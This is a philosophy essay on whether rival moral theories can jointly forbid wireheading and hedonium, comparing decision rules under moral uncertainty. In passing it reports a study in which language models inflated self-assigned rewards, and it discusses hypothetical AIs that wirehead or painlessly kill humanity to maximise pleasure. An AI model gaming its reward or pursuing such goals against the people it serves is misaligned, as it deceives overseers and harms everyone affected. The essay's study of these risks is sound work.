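# Whether moral theories jointly condemn wireheading when hedonism endorses it

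## Wireheading, hedonium and the search for a shared prohibition

Wireheading means producing intense pleasure in a person by acting directly on the brain, rather than through the activities that ordinarily bring pleasure, such as eating, friendship or finishing a hard piece of work. The simplest version runs a current through a wire in the brain. Philosophers use the idea to test theories of what makes a life go well, and people who worry about powerful AI use it as an example of how a well-meant instruction could go wrong. Both uses raise the question of whether people can at least agree to forbid the futures that nearly every credible moral theory rejects, even if nobody knows which theory is correct. A future of engineered bliss seems an obvious candidate for such a ban, but hedonistic utilitarianism, an old and well-known theory, appears to recommend it.

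### The wire and the word

In the early 1950s James Olds, a postdoctoral researcher at McGill University, was sending weak electric currents into the brains of rats. *On 'modified human agents'*, a history of American neuroscience in that period, recounts that one rat kept returning to the place where it had received the current, as if looking for more. Olds and a colleague, Peter Milner, later identified several apparent "pleasure centres" and gave rats a lever with which to stimulate themselves. According to *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry*, rats with an electrode in the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of nerve fibres, will run uphill over hurdles or put up with shocks from an electrified grid to reach the lever, and may press it for 24 hours or more until they drop. The same review includes an unpublished story about macaques that would not let go of the control until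 a mechanic on the air-force base where the experiment took place rigged up a landing-gear motor to pull it out of their hands.

Human trials followed, and in 1963 Robert Heath's group at Tulane University published an experiment on a 35-year-old man who had electrodes in eight brain structures and could stimulate himself with a lever and a button. The researchers kept changing which electrode each control activated. *When "altering brain function" becomes "mind control"* treats the episode as a clear instance of mind control, so the experiment is a poor model for a free choice of bliss. Whether frantic lever-pressing shows great pleasure or only a strong urge is a separate question for neuroscience.

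The word "wirehead" is usually credited to the science fiction writer Larry Niven. His *Death by Ecstasy*, first published in 1969, opens with the police finding an asteroid miner dead in an armchair, grinning, with a cord running from a small black cylinder on top of his head to a wall socket. The cylinder is called a "droud", and the opening pages call its user a "current addict", though "wirehead" became the lasting name. Niven explains the habit by referring to the rat experiments, so the word has roots in both fiction and laboratory research. His stories also include the tasp, a device that stimulates a person's pleasure centre from a distance, and the characters consider it a violation to use one on someone without permission. The fiction therefore distinguished, almost from the start, between choosing the stimulation and having someone else choose it.

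Computer scientists have since borrowed the term. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, define wireheading as an agent manipulating the process that measures its reward instead of doing the task the reward is meant to encourage. They trained small language models on three tasks and, in one condition, used each model's grade for its own work as its reward. On a summarising task, one model's reward rose to about 0.95 while the measured quality of its summaries was about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 under outside scoring. The rat and the model both get the signal without the activity that normally earns it. But a model that inflates its own grades need not feel anything, and the moral question about engineered pleasure concerns only the human sense of the word.

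### Pleasure without people

Wireheading changes the source of a person's pleasure but keeps the person. Shulman (2012), in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, described a way to produce pleasure without keeping the person. The Sun puts out far more energy than goes into life on Earth, and animal nervous systems use only part of that share. Very efficient computers could run emulations of those nervous systems for much less energy. A designer who cared only about pleasure could then strip the software down to the features that produce the most pleasure from a given amount of hardware. Shulman called the result "hedonium", and called matter arranged to produce the most pain "dolorium". EA Forum's *Hedonium* entry credits Shulman with introducing the term and lists a broader one, "utilitronium", which can mean matter arranged to produce whatever a given theory regards as valuable.

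Hedonium is matter arranged to yield the most pleasure per unit of resources, with no need for anything like a human life. In a *Science AMA series* discussion, the philosopher Nick Bostrom said that an AI with hedonism as its final goal would omit every mental faculty that is not essential for experiencing pleasure. Curiosity and childhood memories would presumably be left out, unless the pleasure depended on them.

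Shulman also gave the arithmetic. Let H be the units of pleasure that hedonium yields per joule of energy, and D the units of pain that dolorium yields per joule. For someone who counts only pleasure and pain, the value of a colonised galaxy is then roughly

(energy spent on hedonium × H) − (energy spent on dolorium × D),

with expected quantities standing in for known ones. Human and animal life adds so little by comparison that it drops out. Shulman's default guess was that H equals D, because the evolutionary pressures that may have made pain come more easily than pleasure to animals would not bind a designed mind. Knutsson (2017) wrote a reply about efficiency and symmetry, but did not dispute that beings could exist who each feel more pleasure and more pain than humans can. For the question of a shared prohibition, the equality of H and D matters less than the gap between hedonium and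 people. If hedonium yields far more pleasure per joule than human beings do, a pure pleasure-maximiser has a reason to turn human beings into something else.

### What hedonism claims, and what it leaves open

Hedonism about well-being is the view that only pleasure is good, and only pain bad, in itself for the one who experiences it. On this view, money and health are good for a person only through the pleasure they bring or the pain they prevent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* entry uses "pleasure" to include not just bodily sensation but also contentment, gratitude, love, relief and tranquillity. The entry also distinguishes this claim about value from psychological hedonism, the claim that only pleasure and pain motivate people. Someone can believe that people pursue fame, knowledge and revenge for their own sake and still hold that only pleasure is good in itself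 for them.

*A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being* (2016) states hedonism as the claim that any two beings who felt the same pleasures and pains during their lives must have fared equally well and equally badly. (The claim must also specify that pleasure is good and pain bad, since it otherwise fits the perverse view that pain is good and pleasure bad.) This makes wireheading a hard case for hedonism. If a violinist's playing gave her forty years of joy, and a man got exactly the same joy, moment for moment, from an electrode, hedonism implies that neither life went better than the other for the person who lived it.

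Hedonism about well-being does not by itself settle what anybody ought to do. Hedonistic utilitarianism adds that nothing except well-being matters morally, that everyone's pleasures and pains go into a single sum, and that the right act is always the one that yields the greatest total of pleasure minus pain. A hedonist can reject any of these additions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry notes that a theory of well-being has no direct moral implications by itself, and that a person could combine a highly élitist view of the good life with a strict liberal ban on paternalism. A hedonist could similarly believe that the electrode would make her neighbour much better off, but that nobody may install it against his will. The sentence "hedonism endorses wireheading" therefore conflates a claim about what is good for the wirehead with a claim about what it is right for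 the person controlling the electrode to do.

Hedonism has two main rivals as an account of well-being. On desire-satisfaction theories, a person's life goes well to the extent that their desires come true. On objective-list theories, certain things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people in themselves, apart from any pleasure they bring or desire they satisfy. This three-way division comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) and remains standard, though some philosophers argue for a different classification, as *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* does. On either rival view, the electrode can fail to provide something that matters to well-being. Many readers draw the same lesson from Robert Nozick's "experience machine", a thought experiment about a lifetime of delightful illusions.

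### Ruling out what nearly everyone rejects

Some uncertainty about what to do comes from missing facts, such as whether shrimps feel pain, but moral uncertainty remains even when the facts are known. A person can know everything that shrimps feel and still not know how much it counts against a human dinner. Philosophers describe this state with credences, which are the probabilities a person gives to different moral theories being correct. Someone might give hedonistic utilitarianism 0.15, give 0.35 to a version of utilitarianism with a richer account of well-being, and spread the rest over theories of rights and duties. These figures are made up, and real people seldom have exact ones, but they show how someone can have reason to take a theory seriously even if it isn't the one they believe.

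This uncertainty is tolerable in ordinary decisions, because people can change course. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) describes a case where they cannot. An unstoppable genie will return in fifty years, ask for a consistent set of moral principles, and enforce them throughout the universe for ever. If the answer is hedonistic utilitarianism, the genie covers the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each running an endless loop of the most pleasurable experience possible. Muehlhauser and Helm argue that other simple principles would turn out no better if a powerful AI followed them. An AI built to minimise human suffering would, it seems, painlessly kill everybody. An AI built to maximise the satisfaction of human desires might rewire people so that they desire only to lie quietly on the ground. The argument relies on readers being repelled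 by each outcome, and a convinced hedonist may not be repelled by the first. Still, it gives a fair reason to be wary of relying entirely on one theory.

A more modest aim is to agree on what to avoid. Theories that disagree about the best future may still agree that many futures are bad. The easy example is a galaxy of dolorium, which would be filled with maximal pain. A hedonist would consider it dreadful, a desire theorist would object because the minds in it would presumably want the pain to stop, and it would contain nothing on a normal objective list. It is hard to think of a credible account of rights or duties that would permit anyone to create it. People who are unsure what a good future is can therefore still say with some confidence that this is not one, and can ask that a powerful AI never bring it about.

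This strategy is limited because a list of forbidden outcomes doesn't help anyone choose among the outcomes that remain. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) makes a related objection to the idea that people who take the long view should prioritize only reducing existential risk. It argues that this exclusive focus would make sense if likely futures came in just two kinds, extremely good ones and the rest, and that there are many other ways to change how the long-term future goes. A defender of the shared prohibition can accept this and reply that the prohibition was only meant to set a minimum, but it still has to rule out the outcomes people expect it to.

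A prohibition on only those futures that every credible moral theory rejects seems to miss wireheading. If hedonistic utilitarianism is credible and endorses wireheading, the prohibition does not cover it, even though it was meant to. Most readers would expect any sensible list of forbidden futures to include wireheading, which writers on AI risk have long used as a stock example of a disaster. In a discussion of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* that the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) published, for example, an AI with the goal "make us happy" puts electrodes in people's pleasure centres and leaves them on a permanent "bliss loop".

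To avoid this result, one has to give up one of the suppositions. One can deny that hedonistic utilitarianism is credible enough to count, deny that it endorses what its critics say it does, or loosen the rule so that a small share of dissenting credence no longer blocks a prohibition. Alternatively, one can accept the result and admit that reasonable moral theories differ on wireheading. The appeal of each option depends a good deal on the kind of wireheading in question.

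### Four cases of engineered pleasure

"Wireheading" in loose usage covers everything from one person's private choice to the conversion of galaxies. Four cases pull these apart.

**Voluntary wireheading.** A healthy woman of sixty with no dependants reads all the evidence on a permanent pleasure implant, tries it for a month, has it switched off, thinks for a year, and asks for it back. A clinic cares for her body while she spends the rest of her life in bliss. By stipulation, the implant works and she understands what she is giving up.

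In a hypothetical case of imposed wireheading, an AI instructed to make people happy fits every human being with the same implant without asking anyone. Everyone survives in perfect health and intense pleasure, but nobody ever again raises a child or argues with a friend. Muehlhauser and Helm describe a close variant, in which a machine restructures human brains so that lying immobile on the ground feels as good as anything can.

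**Replacement.** The AI works out that human brains produce pleasure inefficiently. It kills everyone painlessly and turns their bodies and the rest of the Earth into hedonium. Total pleasure is now far higher than under imposed wireheading, but no one who was alive before feels any of it.

**Unclaimed resources.** The AI leaves all existing people alone and sends probes to convert distant, uninhabited galaxies into hedonium. Bostrom proposed a compromise of this kind in *Superintelligence*, in which humanity keeps a preserve, say the Milky Way, and something like a hundred billion other galaxies are used to produce pleasure.

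| Case | Consent of those affected | Killing | What the resources would otherwise have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary wireheading | Yes | None | Supported the rest of one ordinary life |
| Imposed wireheading | No | None | Supported everyone's ordinary lives |
| Replacement | No | Everyone | Supported everyone's ordinary lives and those of their descendants |
| Unclaimed resources | No present owner to ask | None | Lain idle, or supported new civilisations |

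The second case removes the consent present in the first, but it also involves all of humanity instead of one person, so an objection to it might rest on either change. We could separate the two changes by considering a single person given an implant by force. The third case adds killing, and the pleasure goes to new minds instead of the victims.

The fourth case is the least settled because it depends heavily on the last column of the table. Hedonium displaces nothing if the distant galaxies would otherwise stay empty, but if people would have settled them, it displaces everything those people might have done there. The galaxies could also be filled with what *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* calls "super-beneficiaries", beings that are superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources. Such beings could have friendships, projects and knowledge as well as pleasure, so a person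 who objects to filling a galaxy with hedonium may not object to filling it with super-beneficiaries.

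## What it means for moral theories to agree in rejecting an outcome

Suppose three advisers with different moral theories each mark the possible futures that a powerful AI must not bring about. Their lists overlap only in part, and someone has to turn them into a single instruction. That instruction could be to avoid only the futures that all three marked, or to avoid any future that at least one marked. Either could pass for following what the theories agree on, but if one adviser is a hedonist who endorses wireheading and the other two reject it, the first instruction allows wireheading and the second forbids it.

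### Two rules that are easily confused

The unanimous rejection rule forbids an outcome only if every credible moral theory rejects it. The common permission rule allows an outcome only if every credible moral theory permits it. Let F₁, F₂ and F₃ be the sets of outcomes that the three theories forbid, and P₁, P₂ and P₃ the sets that they permit. Then, writing ∩ for the outcomes that several sets have in common:

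Unanimous rejection rule: forbidden outcomes = F₁ ∩ F₂ ∩ F₃

Common permission rule: allowed outcomes = P₁ ∩ P₂ ∩ P₃

People probably confuse the two rules because both take an intersection. The unanimous rejection rule bans only what every theory rejects, while the common permission rule permits only what every theory permits. Adding a theory can shorten the list of bans or permissions but never lengthen it, so it can only make the first rule more lenient and the second stricter.

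The common permission rule and the unanimous rejection rule give different results in an example from MacAskill's *Normative Uncertainty* (2014). Jane is choosing between foie gras and vegetarian risotto, which she would enjoy equally. She has high credence in the view that animal welfare has no moral value, which makes the two dishes equally good. She also finds it plausible that animal welfare does matter, which makes the risotto better. MacAskill thinks it is very clear that, in some sense of "ought", she ought to choose the risotto. The common permission rule gives that answer, since only the risotto is acceptable on both views. The unanimous rejection rule forbids neither dish, because one of the views permits the foie gras, so it doesn't guide Jane even though she would give up nothing by choosing the risotto.

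Using the common permission rule for AI as well would run into trouble with theories that demand the best. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, mostly use a convention on which an option is permissible only if no available option is more choiceworthy, meaning more strongly favoured by the theory. Many ordinary moral views let people do less than the best. Utilitarian theories generally don't, and Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, argues that they are the only plausible theories that make nearly every choice a matter of obligation. A strict maximising theory permits only the outcome it ranks first, or the few that tie for first.

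In a simplified example, a hedonistic theory permits only the outcome with the most pleasure. A pluralist theory permits only the outcome with the best mixture of pleasure, knowledge and friendship. A rights theory permits anything that violates nobody's rights. The AI has four options: flourishing, in which people lead much better but still recognisable lives; standstill, in which the world goes on as it is; imposed wireheading; and dolorium.

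| Option | Hedonistic maximiser | Pluralist maximiser | Theory of rights | Unanimous rejection rule | Common permission rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flourishing | Forbids | Permits | Permits | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Standstill | Forbids | Forbids | Permits | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Imposed wireheading | Permits | Forbids | Forbids | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Dolorium | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids | Forbidden | Forbidden |

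The unanimous rejection rule forbids only dolorium. It does not forbid imposed wireheading, because one theory permits it. The common permission rule does forbid imposed wireheading, but it also forbids flourishing and every other option open to the AI. Even doing nothing is forbidden, since it amounts to standstill, which both maximisers forbid. The hedonistic maximiser alone makes the first rule too permissive and the second too strict. Without it, the unanimous rejection rule would forbid imposed wireheading and the common permission rule would allow flourishing.

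The table does not show that adding an option can change what the unanimous rejection rule bans, in a way that few people who want a shared prohibition have in mind. If the AI has a fifth option, replacement, the hedonistic maximiser permits only that option, because it yields more pleasure than imposed wireheading. All three theories then forbid imposed wireheading, so the rule bans it but still allows replacement. As a result, an AI that can only wirehead people may do so, while an AI that can also make hedonium must not wirehead anyone but may kill everybody.

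### Which theories count, and nine-tenths of credence

Both rules require a decision about which theories are credible, and a credence above zero is not enough. Tarsney is sympathetic to regularity, the principle that a rational person gives every claim a probability strictly between 0 and 1 unless it is a logical truth or falsehood. Anyone who follows this principle has a tiny credence in the perverse view that pain is good and pleasure bad. That view permits dolorium, so if it counted, the unanimous rejection rule would forbid nothing.

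A cutoff for each theory, such as a credence of 1%, excludes the perverse view, but the result then depends on how theories are counted. Someone with 15% credence in hedonistic utilitarianism may be unsure how to compare intense pleasures with long ones. If she divides that credence equally among twenty precise versions, each gets 0.75% and falls below the cutoff. Hedonism is then excluded even though her total credence in it is unchanged. Such a division is plausible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* entry notes that if two views count as the same theory only when they can never disagree about what to do, a person's most probable theory may have less than 1% of her credence.

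The near-unanimous rule avoids this problem by adding up credence instead of counting theories. Let R(x) be the total credence of all the theories that reject outcome x. The rule forbids x when R(x) reaches a stated share, such as 90%. If the twenty versions of hedonism agree on which outcome has the most pleasure, they all accept it and together have the same 15% weight as before, while the perverse view has almost no weight.

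For wireheading, the result then depends on how much credence goes to theories that accept it. If hedonistic utilitarianism is the only theory that accepts imposed wireheading and has 15% of credence, R is 85% and the prohibition fails, whereas at 8%, R is 92% and the prohibition stands. Surveys of what philosophers believe about well-being are therefore relevant.

The near-unanimous rule becomes the unanimous rejection rule when the required share of credence is 100%, and the common permission rule when any credence above zero is enough for a ban. Lowering the share from 100% therefore moves us from a rule that forbids too little towards one that forbids too much, and it isn't obvious in advance how far we can safely lower it.

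Even a 90% threshold can be too low, because the near-unanimous rule may then forbid every outcome. Suppose someone divides her credence equally among ten maximising theories, and each theory has a different best outcome. Each theory permits only its own best outcome, so the other nine, which together have 90% of her credence, reject it. The rule therefore forbids all ten of these outcomes. It also forbids every other outcome, since all ten theories reject those. The common permission rule likewise permits nothing in this case.

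The arithmetic generalises. With n maximising theories of equal credence and n different best outcomes, the share of credence that rejects each of these outcomes is

R = 1 − 1/n.

A 95% rule forbids everything once there are twenty such theories, and a 99% rule does so once there are a hundred. If credences are unequal and each theory has one best outcome, a 90% rule allows something only if theories with a combined credence above 10% share a best outcome. A person with one dominant theory will easily meet that condition, but a person who takes her uncertainty seriously may not, since even a small disagreement about the value of equality or the ideal population size could change which future is best.

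The ten outcomes might be versions of much the same future, such as ten flourishing civilisations that differ only in their populations and in how much they spend on art. All ten theories permit "flourishing" if it is listed as a single outcome, but 90% of credence rejects each version if the ten are listed separately. The verdict therefore depends on how finely someone divides up the options before applying the rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry raises the same objection to My Favourite Option, the rule of choosing whatever is most probably permissible. A coarse list would keep flourishing from being rejected here, but a designer who groups outcomes together is already judging which differences matter.

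### Rejected compared with what?

So far, a theory "rejects" whatever it doesn't permit, so a maximising theory rejects everything except the best. This is a strange use of "reject", as an example from MacAskill shows, though he uses the example to argue that people should take moral uncertainty into account when they act.

Susan, a doctor, has one vial of a drug to treat a man called Greg and two chimpanzees, who all have the same illness. She thinks it equally likely that chimpanzee welfare has no moral value and that it has the same value as human welfare. If chimpanzee welfare has no value, giving Greg the whole vial scores 100 and splitting it among all three patients scores 99. If chimpanzee welfare matters as much as human welfare, giving the whole vial to the chimpanzees scores 200 and splitting it among all three scores 199. MacAskill thinks it would be morally reckless not to split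 the drug. But splitting is second best on both views, so if each view permits only its best option, both forbid it. The unanimous rejection rule therefore forbids splitting, the only sensible option, and allows Susan to give the whole vial either to Greg or to the chimpanzees.

Bostrom's compromise would devote the distant galaxies to pleasure and spare the Milky Way. A hedonist would prefer to convert the Milky Way too, while a pluralist might prefer friendship and discovery in every galaxy. If rejecting an outcome means not ranking it best, both would have to reject the compromise, even though each might consider it excellent.

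A usable prohibition needs a lower bar, and there are at least four candidates. A theory could reject an outcome when the outcome is:

- impermissible according to that theory;
- worse than the world as it is today;
- worse than extinction;
- so far short of the best achievable outcome that most of the achievable value is lost.

Some invented numbers show how much the choice matters. A pluralist who thinks pleasure has some value, but much less without knowledge or friendship, might give extinction a value of 0, today's world 1, flourishing civilisations across many galaxies 1,000, and hedonium across the same galaxies 100. A hedonist might give the first three outcomes the same values but give hedonium 1,000,000. The two theories needn't share a scale, because all the comparisons are within one theory. To set aside the question of killing, suppose each outcome comes about without harming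 anyone now alive.

| What "reject" means | Does the pluralist reject hedonium? | Does the hedonist reject flourishing? |
|---|---|---|
| Impermissible | Yes, flourishing is better | Yes, hedonium is better |
| Worse than today | No | No |
| Worse than extinction | No | No |
| Loses most achievable value | Yes, it loses 90% | Yes, it loses 99.9% |

The pluralist considers hedonium a terrible waste, but by her own figures it is still a hundred times as good as the present world. Under a rule that rejects only outcomes worse than extinction, she could not reject it. A pluralist who thinks pleasure is worthless without understanding would rank hedonium equal to extinction, and so below today's world. To rank it below extinction, she would have to believe that it is positively bad, perhaps because it is degrading in some way. That is a much stronger claim than saying it lacks most of what matters.

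The pluralist rejects hedonium on the same two bars on which the hedonist rejects flourishing. With these figures, no bar makes the condemnation of hedonium unanimous, because the hedonist never rejects it. But the "loses most achievable value" bar can help the near-unanimous rule. If 92% of credence goes to views like the pluralist's and 8% to the hedonist's, a 90% rule with that bar forbids hedonium and permits flourishing, which is the result most readers want. This combination looks the most promising so far, though it needs the views that make up the 92% to agree well enough about what counts as flourishing.

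How much the theories need to agree also depends on the bar for rejecting an outcome. Suppose each of the ten maximising theories gives its own best outcome 100 and the other nine best outcomes 60. If "reject" means "loses most achievable value", no theory rejects any of the ten, and the near-unanimous rule allows them all. If the 60 falls to 40, 90% of credence again rejects every one. The rule therefore rejects all ten only when each theory implies that the others' best outcomes lose most achievable value, and disagreement about which outcome is best isn't enough.

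This bar also asks for more information than the others. MacAskill and colleagues sort moral theories by what their numbers mean. An ordinal theory says which options are better, but not by how much. On an interval scale, the sizes of the gaps between options are meaningful, but the zero point is arbitrary, as it is for temperature in Celsius. Only on a ratio scale is there a real zero. Suppose the pluralist's theory has just an interval scale, and she adds 1,000 to all her values. Hedonium now has 1,100 and flourishing 2,000, so hedonium seems to achieve 55% of the best instead of 10%, although nothing in her theory has changed. To give "most of the value" a meaning, she has to choose a reference point. If she chooses extinction, the share that outcome x achieves is

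(value of x − value of extinction) ÷ (value of the best outcome − value of extinction),

which comes to 10% with either set of numbers.

Even that does not help with an ordinal theory. Kantian ethics, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes it, classifies actions by whether they satisfy or violate the categorical imperative, Kant's supreme principle of morality, without rating one wrong as ten times as bad as another. If someone gives such theories a quarter of her credence, then theories holding at most 75% of it can reject an outcome for losing most achievable value, and a rule that requires 90% forbids nothing. She could count only the theories that give an answer, or apply a different bar to the others, such as impermissibility. Both options seem defensible, but the choice will affect what the AI may do.

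The other thresholds only require a theory to rank outcomes, but they have problems too. If "reject" means "worse than extinction", the rule can never forbid extinction, because extinction isn't worse than itself. An AI that painlessly killed everyone would therefore not violate it. "Worse than today" avoids this problem, since most theories would rank extinction below the present. But it permits any future even slightly better than the present, even if a much better one was possible.

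Whichever bar for agreement is used, a list of final outcomes leaves out what an AI does to people, which is what theories of rights mainly object to. Hedonium made from murdered people might be physically identical to hedonium made in a galaxy that was always empty. MacAskill's definition of an option solves this problem because it can include the act, the intention and the motive as well as the outcome. The list should therefore have separate entries for "hedonium, by killing everyone" and "hedonium, in places nobody was using".

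### Rankings that every theory shares

One could use each theory to compare two outcomes instead of judging one. The best-known method of this kind is the economist Amartya Sen's intersection ordering, which ranks x above y only if every admissible ranking does. If the rankings differ on a pair, the ordering leaves that pair unranked. In his Nobel lecture, Sen (1999) applied this idea to comparisons between people's lives, which he said may be only partial and often rest on "the intersection of different points of view".

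Partial agreement of this kind can be enough for action. The main historical example in *Reason and Justice* (Sen 2016) is slavery. Adam Smith would probably have given markets a bigger role in a society after slavery than Mary Wollstonecraft would have liked, but they could agree firmly that slavery had to end without sharing a picture of the perfectly just society. Someone who wants a shared prohibition for AI hopes for the same kind of agreement. They can have it for dolorium, since all three theories in the first table rank it last.

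Sen also distinguishes an optimal option, which is at least as good as every other, from a maximal one, which no other option beats. In his example, terrorists threaten to destroy the ancient city of Nineveh without killing anyone, and to kill a thousand people somewhere else, and a man called Ashraf can stop only one of these crimes. Even after thinking hard, Ashraf may be unable to say that either rescue is at least as good as the other, though he can be quite sure that both losses are less bad than the destruction of the whole of Iraq. Both rescues are then maximal and neither is optimal. Sen holds that reason permits Ashraf to choose either one, and that he would be wrong to feel he must find the best option before he acts.

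This comparative approach avoids the mistake about Susan. If "reject" means "judge impermissible", the unanimous rejection rule forbids an option whenever each theory ranks some alternative above it, even if the alternatives differ between theories. Sen's ordering places one option below another only if every theory ranks it below that same alternative. Giving the whole vial to Greg is better than splitting it on one view, and giving it to the chimpanzees is better than splitting it on the other, but no option is better than splitting it on both. So splitting is maximal, and Susan may choose it. It is not the best option, though, because the two reckless options are also maximal.

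### Dominance, and why wireheading and flourishing stay unranked

Philosophers who write about moral uncertainty use a principle called dominance, which is closely related to Sen's ordering. In MacAskill's version, which Tarsney quotes, if some theories in which a person has credence give her reason to choose x over y, and none gives her reason to choose y over x, then she should choose x. Unlike Sen's ordering as defined above, dominance allows for ties. One of Jane's views ranks the two dishes equally, so her views don't all rank the risotto higher, but the risotto still dominates.

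Tarsney shows that dominance can settle real questions. A billionaire gives a million dollars a year to the local art museum, and a friend suggests funding a life-saving health programme in poor countries instead. Tarsney finds it highly implausible that switching would be wrong, at least if she has promised the museum nothing, and quite possible that not switching would be. Dominance therefore favours the health programme, and the billionaire doesn't need to know whether helping the distant poor is a strict duty or merely admirable, because switching is permissible on either view.

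In the table of three theories, dominance removes standstill, because both maximising theories rank flourishing above it and the rights theory permits both, so we can treat the rights theory as indifferent between them. But dominance doesn't remove imposed wireheading, because hedonism ranks it above flourishing, while pluralism and the rights theory rank it below. This result is unsettling, since the method discards a continuation of ordinary life and keeps the plan to put an electrode in everybody's head.

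Tarsney notes that for anyone with positive credence in classical utilitarianism, dominance can never require an option that fails to maximise utility. Classical utilitarianism counts utility in pleasure and pain, so if wireheading produces the most pleasure of the available options, dominance cannot require such a person to choose flourishing instead. Likewise, a little credence in pluralism or in rights prevents dominance from requiring wireheading. Sen's ordering sets an even stricter condition for ranking one option above another, so it also leaves wireheading and flourishing unranked. Adding more theories may remove an agreed ranking but can never restore one that disagreement has already removed.

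Being unranked is different from being tied. If flourishing and imposed wireheading were equally good, a small improvement to flourishing, such as a cure for migraines, would make it better than imposed wireheading. But as long as the hedonist still thinks the electrodes produce more pleasure, the two options remain unranked even after the improvement. Someone who used only these methods would have no grounds to object to either choice or to call either one right.

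Sen calls incompleteness in a ranking assertive when it remains after all the reasoning is done, and tentative when more information or reflection might remove it. If hedonism might one day turn out to be clearly true or clearly false, the incompleteness in ranking wireheading against flourishing is tentative. Sen warns against using this to avoid a decision that has to be made now, and cites Buridan's ass, which starved between two haystacks because it couldn't tell which was better. But it's hard to see what harm would come from putting off the decision about wireheading everyone. An irreversible choice between two unranked futures can usually wait, and waiting gives us time in which we might learn how to rank them.

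A defender of the prohibition could also reply that hedonism is only one view, and perhaps an unlikely one. Tarsney's account of dominance gives this reply some support. Strictly speaking, dominance requires certainty that one option is at least as good as another, and under regularity nobody is ever certain of that. Tarsney concludes that dominance is useful as an approximation to other ways of reasoning, such as weighing expected value, when any view that favours the other option is highly improbable. The approximation seems safe for dolorium, because the dissenting view is that pain is good. But hedonism, the dissenting view on wireheading, is one of the main theories in the history of ethics, so the defender would have to argue that our credence in it should be small enough to neglect.

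Dominance does rank some forms of wireheading against each other. If a woman would feel exactly the same pleasure from an implant whether she chose it or had it forced on her, and nobody else is affected, the hedonist is indifferent between the two cases. The rights theorist prefers the case with consent, and so does anyone who thinks it matters that people get what they want. The voluntary case therefore dominates, and even a person with high credence in hedonism has a reason to get her consent.

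But dominance again fails to rank two options if a hedonist would lose anything, however little, under the one the other theories prefer. Compare two plans for an AI that can reach a hundred billion galaxies besides our own. One converts everything into hedonium, including the Milky Way and everyone in it. The other, Bostrom's compromise, spares the Milky Way. A rights theorist and a pluralist would both greatly prefer the compromise, but a hedonist would lose roughly one part in a hundred billion of the available pleasure. That loss is enough to leave the two plans unranked under both dominance and Sen's ordering.

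## Whether hedonism really endorses wireheading

The hedonist in those comparisons always wanted more hedonium, even at the price of the Milky Way. Whether a hedonist has to want that depends on several premises, and most of them don't come from hedonism about well-being. The argument goes like this:

1. Only pleasure is good in itself, and only pain is bad in itself.
2. An outcome is better the greater its total of pleasure minus pain, no matter who feels them.
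3. The right act is always the one that brings about the best available outcome.
4. The same matter and energy would yield more pleasure as hedonium than in human lives, with or without electrodes.
5. So anyone who can turn the available matter and energy into hedonium ought to do it.

Hedonism about well-being supplies only part of premise 1, since it concerns what is good for someone rather than what makes the world better. Premises 2 and 3 come from utilitarianism. Premise 4 is an empirical claim, which no moral theory can supply.

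Premise 2 is stronger than it looks. It adds up pleasures regardless of how evenly they are spread, and it counts pleasure in a mind created tomorrow as much as pleasure in someone already alive. A hedonist could reject the second part and care only about existing people. She would still have a reason to put electrodes in all of them, but she would strongly oppose replacing them with new minds, because everyone alive would lose a lifetime of possible bliss and get nothing in return.

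In an early version of the problem, from 1877, the economist Francis Edgeworth asked how to divide a fixed amount of stimulus, tied to a fixed quantity of material resources, among a given set of sentient beings so as to produce the most happiness. *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism* (2025) describes this as the central problem of what Edgeworth called "exact utilitarianism". In the argument for hedonium, the set of beings is also open to choice, so producing the most happiness means choosing the beings that get the most happiness from the available resources.

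### From wireheaded people to hedonium

Muehlhauser and Helm imagine a genie that enforces whatever moral principles it receives. They call it a "Golem Genie", after the creature in Jewish folklore that does exactly as it is told. It causes trouble because it is powerful enough to reach its goals by methods no human would expect, and because it follows instructions literally, without common sense.

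When they replace the genie with an AI, the result depends on how the programmers define pleasure. In the neuroscience of human pleasure, certain brain regions add a "pleasure gloss" to sensations that are not pleasant in themselves. If the programmers use this definition, the AI could impose wireheading by applying the maximum gloss to everything people feel, or to a single experience that is easy to arrange. If they instead count anything that functions as a reward signal, in a brain or in a computer, the AI could replace people with trillions of tiny minds, each running its signal up to the highest number it can. This broader definition is closer to hedonistic utilitarianism, which is not limited to human pleasure, provided that the tiny minds feel something.

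A hedonistic utilitarian who asks the genie for the most pleasure and gets a universe of bliss loops has received the outcome that her theory ranks highest, so I think it would be a mistake to blame the genie's literalness. By contrast, someone who asks a golem to polish a dish doesn't want it worn as thin as paper. Muehlhauser and Helm conclude from most people's dislike of worlds of bliss loops that pleasure is not the only thing we value. That is an argument against hedonism, but it gives a hedonist no reason to think that her theory implies something else.

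The theory ranks hedonium above wireheaded humans because humans use so much energy. A resting human body uses about 100 watts, of which the brain uses about 20. Even if hedonium's only advantage over a wireheaded brain were that it needs no body, it would yield about five times as much pleasure for the same energy. A designer could save more energy by removing the brain functions that handle balance, vision and breathing.

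A designer of simulated minds who wanted as much pleasure as possible would probably leave out company too. In a simulated society, each mind has to keep track of the others, so a thousand minds that all know one another have 499,500 relationships. If the designer can set each mind's pleasure directly, those relationships use computing power without adding pleasure. Maximizing pleasure could therefore lead to a very different result from maximizing the number of happy lives. At present, anyone who wants more pleasure in the world has to improve the life of some person or animal, but a designer of minds would not have to.

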